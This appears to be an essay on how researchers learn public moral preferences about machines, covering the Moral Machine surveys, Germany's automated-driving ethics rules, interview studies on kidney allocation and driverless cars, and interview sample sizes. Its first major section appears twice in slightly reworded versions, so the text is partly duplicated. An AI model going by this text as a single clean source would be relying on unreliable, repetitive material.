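# Interviews and group deliberation as ways to learn the public's moral preferences about machines

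## Why the public is asked how machines should act, and what surveys leave out

Researchers who want to know how the public thinks machines should act can run a survey, interview people one at a time, or ask a group to argue until its members agree. All three methods are ways to elicit moral preferences. A moral preference is a person's judgement of which action or rule is morally better, as stated or chosen in a study, and elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or form one. Surveys have produced the best-known results, mostly about driverless cars, and the gaps in those results are the main reason to look at interviews and group deliberation as well.

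If a driverless car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing, it might have to either stay on course and kill the people crossing or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A human driver would react in an instant and a court would judge the reaction afterwards, but the car's response depends on what engineers programmed, or left at a default setting, long before. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, reasoned similarly that because current technology cannot prevent every accident, someone has to make these decisions when programming the software.

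A less dramatic version of this choice arises when a car's vision software classifies what it sees. The software produces probabilities, say 60% that a patch of the image is street and 40% that it is a dog. If engineers treat both possible mistakes as equally bad, the car takes the patch for street. If they count missing a dog as twice as bad as braking for nothing, the expected harm of choosing "street" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and that of choosing "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the car takes the patch for a dog. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *What Should AI See?*, point out that the standard setting treats all mistakes as equally bad, so engineers make a moral choice even when they don't notice it. In an online survey, they asked the public how bad each mistake should count as and collected 5,045 proposals. The answers differed significantly between people who took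 the passenger's point of view and people who took that of someone outside the car.

Designers and regulators have practical reasons for wanting such answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that even a solution on which all ethicists agreed would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to switch to the new cars. Regulators who overrule the public also need to know that they are doing so, because they will have to explain themselves after the first bad crash. (Whether public preferences ought to settle the matter is a further question, and Awad and colleagues do not claim that they should.)

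### Trolley-style dilemmas

Most of the surveys borrow their scenarios from a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine's creators, explains that psychologists used the puzzle to study moral judgement by changing one element at a time, such as the number of people on the tracks or the bystander's intention, and observing how people's judgements changed. Some researchers have since made the setting more vivid. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues put participants in the driver's seat in virtual reality and found that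 they mostly steered to spare the greater number.

Critics object that real crashes offer more than two options and no certainty about who dies. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, think the most promising reply is that a single answer to a strange scenario matters less than the contrast between answers to two scenarios that differ in one respect. If large populations show the same contrast, the strangeness of each case is less of a problem. They leave open whether this defence works, and note that it would have to cover nearly every thought experiment in ethics.

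Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, used such scenarios in six online surveys of US residents. In one of them, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one.

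Participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but they were reluctant to buy a car that would make it. They put their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for their own. Participants also did not want the law to require such sacrifices. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties.

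However, *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the same data as showing a slight preference for the harm-minimising car among people who pictured themselves alone, and most car journeys are made alone. Even so, the question of what people prefer has at least three answers here, depending on whether the researcher asks about morality, purchase or law.

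### The Moral Machine and the German rules

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that built the Moral Machine, a website that launched in June 2016 and went viral. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which the car could stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one group of characters and spared the other, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site generated one dilemma at random. It drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. It also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

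The team summarised the clicks as the probability of sparing characters with one attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. For young against elderly characters the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger side in about three out of four such choices. Only two effects were larger, 0.58 for humans over pets and 0.51 for more lives over fewer. Paulo and colleagues list the other effects as 0.35 each for law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status, followed by much weaker preferences (0.16 down to 0.06) for the fit, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course.

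Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in one made up largely of Latin American countries. But visitors chose whether to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what any society wants.

The obvious comparison was with the German commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop. Its rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and the public agreed. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, which conflicts with the public's strong preference for sparing the young. Rule 9 is also unclear about whether numbers should count. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another but adds that general programming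 to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, find this vagueness understandable, since whatever a committee decides, some of its members must stand behind an outcome they opposed.

Rule 8 gets less attention, though it is more fundamental. According to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it in advance in an ethically unquestionable way. The Moral Machine has no answer option for people who hold that view.

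### What a forced choice hides

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much people's answers change when they can choose to treat both groups equally. Some participants in the United States and Britain chose which of two groups to save, as on the Moral Machine, while others also had the equal-treatment option. Because that option did not mention killing, they ran a further study in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table shows three of the contrasts, with the figures for age and number as Paulo and colleagues report them from the supplementary data.

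| Contrast | Two options only | Share choosing equal treatment when offered | Share choosing it when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Nearly everyone who had to choose between saving women and saving men chose women, but most of that preference disappeared when people could decline to choose, because nearly everyone declined. The preference for saving more lives weakened far less when people could decline.

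In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team conceded that visitors could not state outright that age should not count. But they said visitors who thought so could have ignored age in their choices, and the effect of age would have vanished from the results if millions had done this. The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after their 13 dilemmas, could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding stayed strong on the sliders, but the preference for high-status characters weakened, and the most common answer was to treat rich and poor alike.

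I would not lean too hard on either result.

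## Why the public is asked how machines should act, and what surveys leave out

To learn how the public thinks machines should act, researchers can survey people, interview them one at a time, or ask a group to argue until its members agree. All three methods aim to elicit moral preferences. A moral preference is a person's judgement of which action or rule is morally better, as stated or chosen in a study. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or form such a preference. Surveys have produced the best-known results, mostly about driverless cars, and the gaps in those results are the main reason to look at interviews and group deliberation too.

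A driverless car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing. If it stays on course, it will kill the people on the crossing, and if it swerves into a barrier, it will kill its passenger. A human driver would react in an instant, and a court would judge the reaction afterwards. The car's response depends on what engineers programmed, or left at a default setting, long before. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, likewise reasoned that because current technology cannot prevent every accident, someone has to make these decisions when programming the software.

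A less dramatic moral choice also arises when a car's vision software classifies an image. The software produces probabilities, say 60% that a patch of the image is street and 40% that it is a dog. If engineers treat both mistakes as equally bad, the car takes the patch for street. If they count missing a dog as twice as bad as braking for nothing, the expected harm of choosing "street" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and that of choosing "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the car takes the patch for a dog. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *What Should AI See?*, point out that software treats the mistakes as equally bad by default, so engineers make a moral choice even when they don't notice it. They asked the public in an online survey how bad such mistakes are and collected 5,045 proposals. The answers differed significantly between people who took the passenger's point of view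 and people who took the point of view of someone outside the car.

Designers and regulators have practical reasons for wanting such answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, argue that even a solution on which all ethicists agreed would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to switch to the new cars. Regulators who overrule the public also need to know that they are doing so, because they will have to explain themselves after the first bad crash. (Whether public preferences ought to settle the matter is a further question, and Awad and colleagues do not claim that they should.)

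### Trolley-style dilemmas

Most of these surveys borrow their scenarios from a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Psychologists turned the puzzle into a research tool by changing one element at a time, such as the number of people on the tracks or the bystander's intention, and observing how people's judgements changed, as the Moral Machine's creators explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. Some researchers have since made the setting more vivid. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) put participants in the driver's seat in virtual reality and found that they mostly steered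 to spare the greater number.

Critics object that real crashes offer more than two options and no certainty about who will die. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, think the most promising reply is that a single answer to a strange scenario matters less than how answers change when some feature of the scenario changes. If large populations show the same change, the strangeness of each scenario is less of a problem. They leave open whether this defence succeeds, and note that the problem affects almost every use of thought experiments in ethics.

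In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used such scenarios in six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one.

Participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as moral on the whole, but they were reluctant to buy a car that would do it. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other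 people's cars, and 33 as a program for their own. Participants were also less willing to buy a car that the government required to minimise casualties, with a median likelihood of 21, against 59 for an unregulated car.

*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), however, interprets the same surveys as showing a slight preference for the harm-minimising car among people who pictured themselves alone in the car, and adds that most cars carry only one person. Even so, the preferences people report in these surveys depend on whether the researcher asks about morality, purchase or law.

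### The Moral Machine and the German rules

The same three researchers belonged to the larger team behind the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and spread virally. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which the visitor chose whether a car should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. The site generated one dilemma entirely at random and drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two dilemmas for each of six contrasts: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. It also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

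The team summarised the clicks as the difference between the probability of sparing characters with one attribute and the probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. The difference was 0.49 for young over elderly characters, so visitors spared the younger side in roughly three out of four of these choices. Only two effects were larger, 0.58 for humans over pets and 0.51 for more lives over fewer. Paulo and colleagues list the remaining effects as 0.35 each for law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status, and much weaker preferences, from 0.16 down to 0.06, for the fit, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course.

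Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in one that combined Latin America with countries under French influence. But visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what any society wants.

The public's preferences only partly match the rules of the German commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the public did. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, which conflicts with the public's strong preference for sparing the young. It is hard to tell from rule 9 whether the number of victims should matter, because it prohibits offsetting victims against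 one another but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, find this vagueness understandable, since whatever a committee decides, some members must stand behind an outcome they opposed.

Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving arguably raises a more basic problem for surveys. The commission holds that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can program it in advance in an ethically unquestionable way. The Moral Machine has no answer option for people who hold that view.

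### What a forced choice hides

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much people's answers depend on the options they are offered. They asked some participants in the United States and Britain to choose which of two groups to save, as on the Moral Machine, and gave others the additional option of treating both groups equally. Because that option did not mention killing, they ran another study in which it said that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table shows three of the contrasts, with figures for age and number that Paulo and colleagues report from the supplementary data.

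| Contrast | Two options only | Share choosing equal treatment when offered | Share choosing it when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Most people who had to choose between saving women and saving men chose women, but almost everyone who was allowed to decline did so. The preference for saving more lives weakened far less when people had that option.

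In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team conceded that visitors could not say directly that age should not count. They added that visitors who thought so could have ignored age in their choices, and that if millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after their 13 dilemmas, could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding stayed strong, but on the slider for social status the most common answer was equal treatment.

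Neither set of results is conclusive. The site started the sliders at positions it had estimated from each user's earlier clicks, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people dislike contradicting what they have just done. Equal treatment could mean ignoring who the victims are, or it could mean choosing at random, which would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody wants that. Researchers would have to ask participants which meaning they had in mind.

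The Moral Machine website records visitors' choices but not their reasons. A visitor who spares a child may think that the child has more years to lose, or may have reacted instinctively to the picture of a pushchair, and the site records the same click. The platform's creators complain in Behavioral Scientist that ordinary opinion polls often obscure why people answer as they do, but their own platform has the same problem.

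The site also doesn't challenge visitors' answers. The philosopher John Harris, whose attack Paulo and colleagues discuss at length, dismisses these answers as "unconsidered preferences". His dismissal is hasty because people might give the same answers after careful thought, but a researcher who asks only once cannot tell. Responses to the slider for social status suggest that some preferences may fade when people see them spelled out. The site didn't present visitors with the case against counting age, so it is unclear whether that preference would have faded too.

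Surveys still have advantages. No team of interviewers could put nine factors, in millions of combinations, to people in over 200 countries and territories. Because the Moral Machine site randomised its scenarios, Awad and colleagues could separate the effect of a victim's age from the effect of jaywalking, which a person talking about one imagined crash would probably mix up. Everyone faced the same kind of question, so researchers can compare countries such as France and Japan. The differences between countries also match outside evidence, which suggests that the answers were not just noise. The further a country is from the United States on a standard measure of cultural distance, the more its Moral Machine preferences differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

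### Range, distribution and consensus

An invented example helps distinguish the different things a researcher might want to know about what a population thinks. Suppose a town of 100 adults is about to get delivery robots, and the question is what a robot should do when it passes someone who has fallen. Seventy residents want it to stop and call for help. Twenty-five want it to call for help and keep going, because someone may be waiting for a delivery of medicine. Five object to any robot that films the pavement.

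The range of views consists of these positions and the reasons for them, however many people hold each. The distribution of views is the split of 70, 25 and 5. Consensus means that every member of a group agrees, and the people in this town don't. If the town votes and the 70 win, the result is a majority decision.

A survey that offers only "stop" and "drive on" would give a fair idea of how those two compare but would miss the objection to filming. Eight long interviews might bring out that objection and people's reasons, though eight residents picked at random would include none of the five objectors about two times in three. The interviews also could not show whether 70% of the town favours stopping or only 50%. If the eight met as a group, they might all agree on something that none of them proposed at the start, such as having the robot stop, call and then delete the recording, but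 nobody would yet know what the other 92 residents thought of it.

### Preferences that form during the asking

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, doubt that people already have preferences about complex and unfamiliar issues, as the argument so far has assumed. People may not know what they want, and the values they then express are labile, meaning that small changes in how the issue is presented or the question worded can shift them markedly. *Measuring labile values* concludes that the elicitation procedure may strongly shape the values of people who lack well-formed ones, and may push them towards overly extreme judgements. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, and Carenini and Poole, in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, say many studies have shown that people make decisions this way.

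People may not yet have settled preferences about driverless cars. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that their results reflected public sentiment when the issue was very new and might not last. Replying to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team said the conflicting results could mean that the two methods measure a single stable set of preferences in different ways, or that they draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that are still forming. Better questions will reveal preferences if they are stable, but otherwise no wording will recover a true answer, and researchers have to decide under what conditions an answer is worth having, for instance after people have learned the facts or heard the objections.

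Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure, in which the questioner openly helps the respondent work out and express a view, though they did not guarantee that this would remove every inconsistency. In environmental research, Satterfield found that tasks built on stories and images helped people express a wider range of values about nature than cost and usefulness alone. Interviews and group discussions are interactive, so the interviewer or the rest of the group helps to form the preference that the researcher reports.

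## Individual interviews and the range of views they reveal

An interviewer can ask a participant what they mean by "treat both groups equally", and ask again if the answer is unclear. Researchers who study moral preferences this way mostly use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions and can add follow-ups. Interviews take time, so researchers usually speak to a few dozen people at most. That can be enough to show the range of views in a population, but it is far too few to show how common each view is.

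### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Hospitals already use software to match kidney donors with patients, and some researchers want to train AI systems on people's moral choices so that the software reflects them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the simple models used for this resemble how people decide who should get a kidney.

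The researchers recruited 20 US residents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. The participants varied in age, politics, education and personal experience of kidney disease, which made a range of views more likely. Each participant heard a short explanation of dialysis and then imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. The interviewer first asked which facts about a patient should count and which should not, and only then brought up further facts from a prepared list, so that the list could not steer the first answers.

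Participants then made three choices, each between two patients. The profiles gave the years of life each patient could expect to gain, their number of dependents, obesity level, likely working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. For the first pair, a computer script set two facts that the participant had called relevant against each other. Someone who cared about dependents and waiting time might have to choose between a patient with three dependents who had waited one year and a patient with none who had waited seven. Keswani and colleagues took the other two pairs, which were the same for everyone, from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. The interviewer encouraged participants to explain each choice.

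The team corrected the automatic transcripts by hand and analyzed them thematically, labeling passages with short codes and grouping related codes into themes. For example, a remark that two more years on the waiting list hardly matter might be coded "ignores small difference" and grouped under one theme with similar remarks about other facts. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then discussed the passages where their codes differed to interpret them more deeply.

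The group split 14 to 6 on the second pair and 12 to 8 on the third. The explanations are more informative than the votes. Most participants thought waiting time should count, but some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some thought whoever had queued longest deserved to go first. Several gave it weight only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewer had told them this is the average life expectancy on dialysis. Participants also disagreed about dependents. Some thought counting them would be unfair to people without children. One participant counted them but gave two children no more weight than one, because a parent's death is an enormous loss either way.

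This matters for anyone who wants to turn such preferences into software, because many existing models are linear. They multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add the results. If each dependent is worth 2 points, a second child adds as much as the first, whatever the patient's age or time on the waiting list. Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit this pattern, and two of them thought dependents matter only when the children, or the patient, are young. When a choice was hard, some participants awarded points much as a linear model does, while others let a single fact decide. On the third pair, one participant chose the patient who would gain more years. Another felt the pros and cons cancelled out and picked whoever had waited longest.

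Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a fact should matter while explaining their views. One had said that working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their answers. These results are roughly what we would expect if people form some of their preferences during the interview.

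Participants also had mixed feelings about handing the decision to a machine. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight. One participant liked that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare people the guilt, while another found a decision without empathy the most frightening part.

### Interviewers who argue back

Keswani and colleagues asked interviewees for their reasons but did not dispute those reasons. In *From Doxastic to Epistemic* (2018), Berner-Rodoreda, Bärnighausen and colleagues use the term "doxastic", from the Greek word for opinion, for interviews that aim to understand people's experiences and opinions. The interviewer may probe but is not supposed to disagree or, in most versions, reveal a view. In an "epistemic" interview, from the Greek word for knowledge, the interviewer challenges what the interviewee says,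 as Socrates did, and the two try to improve their understanding together. The sociologist Robert Bellah and his co-authors interviewed more than 200 middle-class Americans this way in the 1980s, pressing them to spell out assumptions they might have preferred to leave unsaid.

The same article proposes going further with a "deliberative interview," in which the interviewee reads a briefing beforehand and then debates the question with the interviewer as a near-equal. The interviewer is free to state an opinion.

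The team tried this out in Germany. In *“Thought provoking”, “interactive”, and “more like a peer talk”*, Berner-Rodoreda, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2021) report 20 interviews with health experts. They paired the experts by type of job and randomly chose which member of each pair got a deliberative interview and which a conventional one. The interviews were about consent to health policy experiments. In one example, a government randomly assigns the country's clinics either to offer every patient a syphilis test or to carry on as before, and the interviewee considers whether local councils should have a say first.

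Interviewees in the deliberative style did 52% of the talking on average, about as much as the interviewer. They found it harder to stop just answering questions. Six of the ten disagreed with the interviewer or challenged her at some point, but only three asked what she thought. They discussed health policies and policy trials in somewhat more depth than interviewees in the conventional style. The discussions of clinical trials differed little, and some points were more nuanced in the conventional interviews.

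People changed their minds in both deliberative and conventional interviews. In a deliberative interview, a representative of a non-governmental organisation wanted clinics to consent before taking part. The interviewer replied that the clinics with the biggest syphilis problem might refuse, which would bias the results, and the representative came to favour leaving the decision to the government. In a conventional interview, a researcher moved the other way because answering another question brought to mind clinics without the nurses or laboratories to do the testing.

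The most worrying result for research on moral preferences is that interviewees who were unsure of their position tended to agree with the interviewer. They may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have deferred to a confident person, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Members of the public talking about an unfamiliar machine would probably be unsure more often than health experts talking about health policy. The comparison also had few participants, and the groups differed in several ways, including that only the deliberative group received the briefing. The article's lead author conducted all 20 interviews. The study is reasonable evidence that the deliberative style is workable, but only weak evidence that this style is better.

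### Experts and drivers on driverless cars

An interviewer can also challenge people by changing the case, without telling them what to think. A research group in Basel did this with experts who develop or regulate driverless cars. Experts are no substitute for the public, but they make a useful contrast because some of them may have to decide what the software does.

Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024), in *Bearing the weight*, interviewed 24 experts working in Switzerland for about an hour each. Fifteen brought up collisions as an ethical issue, though six of these thought such cases would be too rare to take seriously. Twelve accepted that programmers and designers like themselves carry some moral responsibility for how the cars behave, while five said they had none. When asked where their sense of right and wrong came from, 11 mentioned their upbringing, often their parents or religion. The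 interviewers then asked whether that moral outlook would be a suitable guide for programming a car to handle a collision. Two experts said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. One programmer would refuse to program a car for such a dilemma without clear guidance. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework from outside, and 14 thought a broad mix of people should help write it.

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with a Swiss group of 24 and with 22 experts from other countries. In the first case, a driverless car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers asked what the expert would want to know about the pedestrians, without describing them, so the expert had to come up with the relevant features. In the second case, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the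 pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewer then tried to shift each answer by adding people, changing someone's age, making someone pregnant or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases, and eight changed them in both. Six changed their answers only in the first case and two only in the second. Eleven wavered without settling on a new answer, and the researchers classed the remaining six as evasive.

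The most common consideration, which 17 experts raised, was how many people would die. That fits the public's strong preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine data, but some experts had a reason that those data could not show. They argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so steering away from the group is safer and easier to program. Ten experts put the rules of the road first. Ten appealed to responsibility, and eight experts used it to defend their answer to the boulder case however the interviewer changed the case. They argued that the occupant, unlike the person on the pavement, had accepted the risk of travelling by car. Five cared about whether the victims were good people, and three insisted on protecting the occupant whatever happened.

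The treatment of the six "evasive" experts shows how much interview findings depend on the way researchers analyse the answers. One expert said that the car should toss a coin if it cannot tell anything about the people, and that the technology should stop if this would have to happen more than very rarely. Another rejected the two options and wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles. Both are recognisable moral positions, and the first is one of the two things that "equal treatment" could mean in Bigman and Gray's surveys. An open question let these experts give answers that the Moral Machine does not offer, but the researchers classified those answers as failures to respond.

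Milford and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews can't show how the considerations rank, such as whether numbers outweigh rules, because each expert faced different follow-up questions. They also nearly always presented the pedestrian case before the boulder case, which may have affected answers to the second.

Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers for 30 to 70 minutes each. They asked first about morally difficult situations the drivers had faced on the road, then about whether self-driving technology is fair. Most of the answers were about jobs. The truck drivers worried about their community's livelihoods, and the drivers as a whole rejected the opinion, expressed by experts in an earlier study, that driving is unsatisfying work whose disappearance could be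 welcome. They also pointed out that human drivers do things besides driving, such as stepping in or calling the police when one passenger threatens another. One Uber or Lyft driver thought public transport was the answer to transport problems.

None of this would have come up in a survey about who should die at a crossing, because such surveys take the machine's arrival for granted, and the drivers treated that arrival as the moral issue. Nine interviews are enough to show that some drivers see it this way, but not how common the concern is. The Uber and Lyft drivers were also a narrow group, all men and mostly students.

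### How many interviews are enough

If researchers choose participants at random, they can calculate the chance that at least one of them holds a particular view. If a share p of the population holds it, the chance that none of n participants does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a view that 10% of people hold, five interviews give a chance of 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

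| Share of people who hold the view | Chance of including it with 5 interviews | Chance with 20 interviews | Interviews needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 230 |

Twenty interviews will therefore usually include any given view that 10% of the population holds, but they are less likely to include all such views. If 10% of people hold each of five views, and nobody holds two of them, the chance that 20 interviews include all five is only about 50%.

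The interviewer also has to get people to mention the view. If only half of those who hold it bring it up, a view held by 10% of people comes up in about 5% of interviews, and the chance of hearing it at least once in 20 interviews drops from 88% to 64%. Good follow-up questions can therefore help as much as extra participants.

Hardly any interview study meets the formula's condition that participants be chosen at random. Most use purposive samples, in which researchers pick people for their job, background or likely opinion, and many add snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. The Basel group did both. A purposive sample can do better than the formula predicts, since a researcher who suspects that cyclists have a distinctive view can invite a cyclist. It can also do worse, especially if participants recommend friends who think as they do. Because the researcher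 does not know each person's chance of being in the study, there is no correct number to put into the formula. The formula is still a useful rough check on claims that a small sample has found every view.

Counts from interviews do not estimate shares of the population. Four of the 20 people in the kidney study changed their minds. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of Americans, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6% and 44%. They were volunteers from a paid research site, which adds an error of unknown size. A participant who does not mention a reason may also still agree with it. Answers are reported for only 14 of the 24 Swiss experts on whether their own morals were a suitable guide, so the eight who said no are a third of the group but more than half of those with a reported answer.

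Many researchers set their sample size by interviewing until saturation, which Milford and colleagues define as the point where interviews produce no significant new findings and the material supports robust conclusions. Milford and colleagues then held two more interviews in each expert group to confirm saturation. This is a weak check, because two random interviews would miss a view held by 10% of people 81% of the time, and a view held by half of them 25% of the time.

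Dubljević and colleagues justify their nine interviews by saying that six are generally recognised as giving 80% of thematic saturation. Saturation measures the share of themes found in a set of interviews, which depends on how many themes there are and how broadly researchers define them. A broad theme such as "worries about jobs" will turn up almost immediately, while a narrow one such as "the driver protects passengers from each other" may take much longer. The chance of finding a given view is a separate measure, and with six random interviews it reaches 80% only if at least about 24% of people hold that view.

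The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, have a more basic objection. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting transcripts, so a fresh reading could always produce another theme. The kidney researchers followed their advice, judging the quality of the material as it came in and stopping when they thought it was rich enough to answer their question. This makes the role of judgement more explicit but gives outsiders little to check. Saturation seems a sensible reason to stop when the aim is to understand common reasons, but it is poor evidence that no rare objections exist, and those are part of the range of views too.

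### Reasons that come after the choice

Asking people for their reasons is less useful if they make up those reasons after reaching a judgement, and two lines of psychological research suggest that they sometimes do. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Many students condemned the act and cited dangers that the story had ruled out. When they ran out of arguments, they often condemned it anyway. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as a sign that people usually judge by intuition and then use reasoning to defend the judgement.

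The other finding is choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers later used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Many participants again missed the change, and some argued for the opposite of the position they had marked minutes earlier.

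In response to the first finding, Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that nobody gets hurt. If so, their worries about harm were sincere, and they were less dumbfounded than they appeared. This objection does not apply to choice blindness, where people defend a choice they never made.

The objection that people may invent their reasons afterwards matters more for some uses of interviews than for others. A regulator who wants to know which justifications citizens would accept can use a reason that played no part in the original judgement, as long as the person still stands by it on reflection. Someone who wants to build software that decides the way people do needs the actual process, so an invented reason is misleading. The kidney researchers wanted the process, so the objection is more serious for them. After the three choices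 between patients, they showed participants five descriptions of how someone might decide. Many said that giving each fact a weight matched their own approach best, but they could only say which facts weighed more, not how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues put more trust in the reasons people gave while choosing, which is sensible, though those are self-reports too.

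Researchers can partly test a stated reason by changing the facts of the case. If an expert protects the pedestrian because the occupant accepted the risk of driving, adding more occupants should not change the answer, and for eight of the experts it didn't. But an expert who wanted to look consistent would also have kept the same answer, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Repeating the case some weeks later, when people have forgotten what they said, would be more convincing.

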